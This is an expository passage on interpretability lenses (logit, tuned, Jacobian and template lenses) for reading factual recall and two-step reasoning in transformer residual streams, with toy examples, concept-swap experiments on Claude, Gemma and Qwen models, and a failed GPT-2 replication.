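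Many contributions cancel, so the number of components counted depends on the method. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divided predictions among individual MLP neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output). Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token typically totaled seven times the net contribution. For a net contribution of 10 logits, some components would lower the token's logit by a total of 70 and others would raise it by a total of 80. A count based on absolute sizes therefore includes thousands of components whose effects largely cancel, while a count based on the net total includes a few dozen.

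Oskin checked these small sets by deletion. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components accounted for 90 percent of a typical prediction's net contribution. Removing 13 of them changed the predicted token, while removing 13 random components didn't. Eight were enough to produce the token when Oskin set every other neuron and attention channel at that position to zero and let the eight recompute their outputs. Eight random components did not produce the token in any of 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, 2 to 16 components were enough.

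These predictions come from general text, and the deletions leave all earlier positions intact. For a question about Poland, the model could still do all its usual processing at the country's name, so a few components at the last position may be enough to produce "Warsaw", even if recalling it takes many more at the country's name.

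## Reading early and middle layers with the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

A model does much of its processing of a name like "Poland" in its early and middle layers, where the logit lens often gives noise. Either the residual stream doesn't contain the answer yet, or it contains the answer along a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't map to the answer's token. In the second case, a lens that corrected for the difference in direction could find the answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens does.

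### An answer stored along another direction

In an invented model, vectors have two entries and there is no normalization. The unembedding row for Warsaw is (1, 0), and the row for Paris is (0, 1). After an early layer, the remaining layers together rotate every vector 90 degrees clockwise, so (x, y) becomes (y, −x).

| Question about | Early vector | Early scores, Warsaw / Paris | Final vector | Final scores, Warsaw / Paris |
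|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (0, 2) | 0 / 2 | (2, 0) | 2 / 0 |
| France | (−2, 0) | −2 / 0 | (0, 2) | 0 / 2 |

At the early layer, the logit lens gives "Paris" for both questions, although the two vectors are as easy to tell apart as they are at the end. Anyone who knew the rotation could apply it first and read both answers correctly.

The rotation also makes readings of single blocks misleading. A block can only add to the stream, so it turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) by adding (2, −2). Decoded alone, that output raises Warsaw by 2 and lowers Paris by 2, so the block appears to have recalled the capital when it only rotated an answer that was already in the stream.

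Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, looked for such changes in 12-layer models of GPT-2 small's size. Five of the nine training runs produced usable models. The directions that represent concepts rotated together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted to the residual stream as a whole rather than to the concepts, predicted their new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming no change. Three such rotations in the same plane would turn a concept's direction almost 90 degrees from where it started.

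However, this turning does not carry the answer to the output, because it leaves the concepts about as far from the vocabulary directions as before. Over the last few layers, the best-fitting rotation accounted for only 38 percent of the change in the stream. The stream also became 1.74 times longer, and a rotation cannot change length. Oskin concludes that late MLP blocks add the answer as new content. The invented model therefore shows why early readings can fail, but not how the answer usually reaches the output, at least in these small models.

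Oskin also decoded each block's output and measured its angle to the final logits. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees for attention outputs at every layer. For MLP outputs, it was about 85 degrees through most of the network and 55 degrees at the end. Oskin proposes that these large angles keep attention from blurring predictions when it averages vectors from many positions. Turning the vectors 10 degrees towards the vocabulary directions before attention averaged them did 64 times as much damage as turning them 10 degrees in random directions. When each position kept its own turned vector instead of mixing it with others, the ratio fell to 1.05.

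An output can promote the answer even when the angle between its logits and the final logits is near 90 degrees. Suppose an attention output raised "Warsaw" and no other token. Even if the final logit of "Warsaw" were five times the typical size, the angle between the two lists of 50,257 logits would be about 89 degrees. Direct contributions to the predicted token's logit are better evidence, and in Oskin's models the late MLP blocks supplied nearly all of that logit. But those figures come from ordinary text, where few predictions depend on a fact about a named subject.

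### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens treats the outputs of all later blocks as zero. Those outputs are not zero on average, and the model may rely on their average as a constant. The tuned lens adds a learned constant and a learned change of coordinates:

TunedLens_l(h) = W_U · Norm(A_l h + b_l)

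Each layer l has its own square matrix A_l and vector b_l. Training adjusts them to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, while the model stays fixed. The target is the model's own output, whether or not it is correct, so adding facts that the model lacks would not help the lens reduce the loss. In the invented model, A_l would become the 90-degree rotation and b_l would be zero.

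The tuned lens works in models where the logit lens fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no sensible predictions before layer 21 on a sample text. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Across the models tested, the tuned lens's predictions had much lower perplexity than the logit lens's.

The tuned lens also reduces the logit lens's bias towards particular words. When predictions are averaged over a large text sample, those of the logit lens differ from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore rank first in many logit-lens readings because of this bias and not because of the prompt.

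The coordinates seem to change gradually from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with little loss, but worse where the statistics of the residual stream had changed more. One exception is a sudden change at layer 4, where two entries of the vector begin to vary far more than the rest.

A trained map can also predict an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose an early vector contains "Poland" and "capital", and the model combines them into "Warsaw" ten layers later. Training rewards the lens for predicting "Warsaw" from the early vector, so the recall would appear to happen ten layers too early.

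Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on information that the model uses. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's stream. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on information irrelevant to the model's output. It doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the model also uses the information about "Poland" and "capital".

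Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw such shortcuts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question required the model to identify Mars as an intermediate step to the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first. In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every prompt.

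### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens that measures how the model responds to small changes. If one nudges the stream at layer l and position t, the final vectors at that position and all later ones shift slightly. The Jacobian describes this shift, here across all the remaining layers and not just one block as in *Query Lens*. The lens uses its average,

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], for t′ ≥ t

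where E stands for the average over positions t, positions t′ and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. The result is one square matrix per layer. The readout is

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. In the invented model, J_l is the 90-degree rotation, so the Jacobian lens reads both capitals correctly.

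The matrix W_U J_l has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction in the stream at layer l. The row for "spider" is the direction in which a small push would most raise the model's score for "spider" at the current or a later position, on average over ordinary text. The dot product of this row with the stream is the lens's score for "spider" before normalization.

The Jacobian lens suits factual recall because it counts later positions as well as the current one. After "Michael Jordan", the word "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but likely to appear soon afterwards, so a lens aimed at the next token can easily miss it at "Jordan", where the model looks the fact up. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions, because versions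 limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

The other difference from the tuned lens is that a Jacobian measures the effects of a change, while a trained map also picks up correlations. By Stein's lemma, if the stream followed a normal distribution, the best linear prediction of a layer's output would have the same matrix as the layer's average Jacobian. Oskin compared these matrices in the 12-layer models. Their cosine similarity was 0.98 on artificial, normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, but only 0.44 on the real ones.

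The Jacobian lens still picks up some associations. When Claude has read only "shark" in a list of words, the readout includes "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". If pushing the stream towards "Poland" makes "Warsaw" more likely in enough ordinary texts, "Warsaw" will appear in readings of "Poland" too, even if the prompt has nothing to do with capitals.

### Comparison with the logit lens

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for four of the other sets, including arithmetic and multilingual prompts.

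The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens mainly in the middle of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses give noise in the first third of the layers. On the question about Mars, the Jacobian lens then gives "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in the layers before 58 percent of the depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the last few layers, all the lenses agree on the next token.

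On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken word changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for that word.

### The legs of the animal that spins webs

A model could complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" by identifying the spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

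*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tests a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, then "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. This order matches what two-step recall predicts, but it comes from a single prompt.

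Reading "spider" doesn't show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchanged it for another animal. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, which finds how much of each direction the stream h contains. The swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two numbers in c. Everything in the stream outside the plane of the two directions stays the same. In an invented case, later layers add 2 to the logit of "8" for each unit of "spider", and 2 to the logit of "6" for each unit of "ant":

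| | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" | Added to "8" | Added to "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 3 | 0.5 | +6 | +1 |
| After the swap | 0.5 | 3 | +1 | +6 |

When the researchers made the swap at every position, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, each with a random replacement from the same category, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each gave the answer that matched the replacement 70 percent of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 54 percent of the time.

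The swap might work only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", so that exchanging animals also exchanges some of the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate word or the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. If overlap explained the effect, both swaps would have worked at the same depth.

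The researchers also built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split it into a part made from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. The lens therefore misses most of what the stream holds about the intermediate concept, but the part it captures accounts for most of the effect on the answers to these questions.

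*MicroLens* found weaker evidence in Gemma-3-4B, where swapping in a state made the model output a state rather than that state's capital. *MicroLens* intervened only at the last position, whereas Gurnee and colleagues changed all positions, including those where the model first computes the intermediate concept. Model size may also contribute to the difference in results.

### Replication on Qwen

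*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, with one important exception. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the argument from timing doesn't hold for those prompts.

The review describes another way a model could answer "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". It could derive a general French direction from "champagne" and a capital-city direction from the rest of the prompt, and their sum could point to "Paris" without the model ever identifying France as a separate step. Swapping the "France" direction for another country's would still change the answer, because the "France" direction shares the general French component. The review calls this explanation unlikely for the Claude results, given their timing, and says the poetry and arithmetic experiments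 are harder to explain this way. It also says that errors in the lens directions should matter more for interventions than for readings, since an imperfect direction removes only part of a concept and disturbs other things.

### One-step recall

In prompts such as "The capital of Poland is", the subject is already stated. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in several such prompts, and the model named China's capital, language and continent. Of 48 country swaps, 42 put the new country's fact first. Swaps worked less often for months, rarely for animals, and never for numbers. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept had only a weak lens reading before the swap.

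The paper nevertheless lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need these directions. Its evidence comes from removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below the smaller Haiku model's. The results for recall are therefore mixed.

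Swapping in a rival country shows that the direction can control the answer. For the same fact, the model may not need that direction, because other parts of the stream may still identify France after it is removed.

### A failed test on GPT-2

An independent experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens to two GPT-2 models and measured how highly it ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The experimenter counted the remaining layer as a win for the Jacobian lens, but the reported ranks are practically equal, at 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

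This result counts against the Jacobian lens less than it appears to, because the lens isn't meant to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues report that it was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude, behind the logit lens through most of the network. A lens that gave "spider" in the middle layers would score badly on the spider question, because the next token there is "8".

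The experimenter's second measure, which is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose, compared the probabilities that the lenses gave to the words one to five positions ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens's log-probabilities were lower by 8 to 9 nats, so its probabilities were thousands of times smaller. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5 nats one position ahead to about 7 from the third position onward. The Jacobian lens is supposed to show what the model could output in some suitable context, not what it outputs in this one, and many of the words ahead are common words with little connection to a recalled fact. Even so, a lens built from effects on later positions should predict later words better than this, and the result is a reason to distrust it in GPT-2 small.

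The way the lens was fitted may be part of the problem. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which suggests that unusual vectors at the start of a text distort the average. However, Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain from leaving out early positions when they fitted the lens on Claude. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2 models, so there is less for another lens to correct.

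Neither measure checks for unspoken intermediate words. A better test would be to take two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly, look for the intermediate word with each lens, and then swap that word for another. GPT-2 small may answer too few such questions correctly for this to work. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the structure they describe depends on model size.

### Decoding attention and MLP outputs

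The mathematics allows both lenses to decode single blocks, because multiplying by a matrix preserves the sum of the embedding and the block outputs:

J_l h_l = J_l x_0 + Σ (J_l a_i + J_l m_i), for i = 1 to l

If the same fixed normalization scale is used throughout, the Jacobian-lens scores of the separate outputs therefore add up to the score of the whole stream. The same holds for the tuned lens's matrix A_l, as long as we count the constant b_l only once, like a LayerNorm bias.

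This works only if all the outputs pass through the same matrix. Scores from different layers' matrices do not add up to anything the model computes. Suppose that, in the invented model, an early attention block wrote the whole vector (0, 2). Its Jacobian-lens score for Warsaw is 2. The later block that completes the rotation adds (2, −2), which also scores 2 for Warsaw. The scores total 4, but Warsaw's final logit is 2. The first score already includes the later block's response, so the sum counts that response twice. The same double counting affects *Query Lens*.

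In most models, the MLP block's input includes the output of the attention block in the same layer, so an attention output needs a slightly different matrix from an MLP output. The right Jacobian for attention starts between the two blocks. The Jacobian lens averages the effects of small changes over ordinary text, so it can't predict the effect of removing a large output from one particular prompt.

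Such readings could be most useful at the subject, where outputs do not contribute directly to the answer but still have nonzero Jacobian-lens scores, because the lens counts effects on later positions. A researcher could use them to look for the first MLP block at "Poland" whose output tends to make models say "Warsaw", then patch that output to see whether the answer depends on it.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to fixed directions in the weights of attention heads and in sparse networks that imitate MLP blocks, rather than to whole attention or MLP outputs. One feature in such a network responds to the concept of water, in several languages, together with common French words such as "avec". Its output direction decodes to "eau", the French word for water. Decoding this direction shows what the feature is built to do, whereas decoding an output shows what a block wrote on one prompt.

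### Facts with no single token

Both lenses still give one score per vocabulary token, so they have no single score for a word that spans several tokens. For the concept of photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens can at best give the fragment "phot", and "blackmail" appears as "black". Averaging the scores of a word's fragments does not help. Many names and titles in factual questions have the same problem.

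Gurnee and colleagues tried a second method for longer words, which they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, a model wrote short passages that would naturally end with that word but stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the stream at the end of these passages to get a vector μ_w for word w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the stream over all the passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting the mean removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot for other reasons.

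On 126 two-step questions, the Jacobian lens found fewer intermediate words as the words lengthened from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the nationality given for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens is trained on passages that lead up to a word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes finds the final answer instead of the intermediate word. It also covers only words listed in advance.

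A concept can also appear under an unexpected name. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens gave 21, 42 and 49, but it gave "doubled" instead of the operand 2. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form that the lens does not read.

A ranked list also doesn't show how its words are related. If a prompt mentions both Poland and France, the top words might be "Poland", "France", "Warsaw" and "Paris", but the list wouldn't show whether the model has matched each country with its capital.
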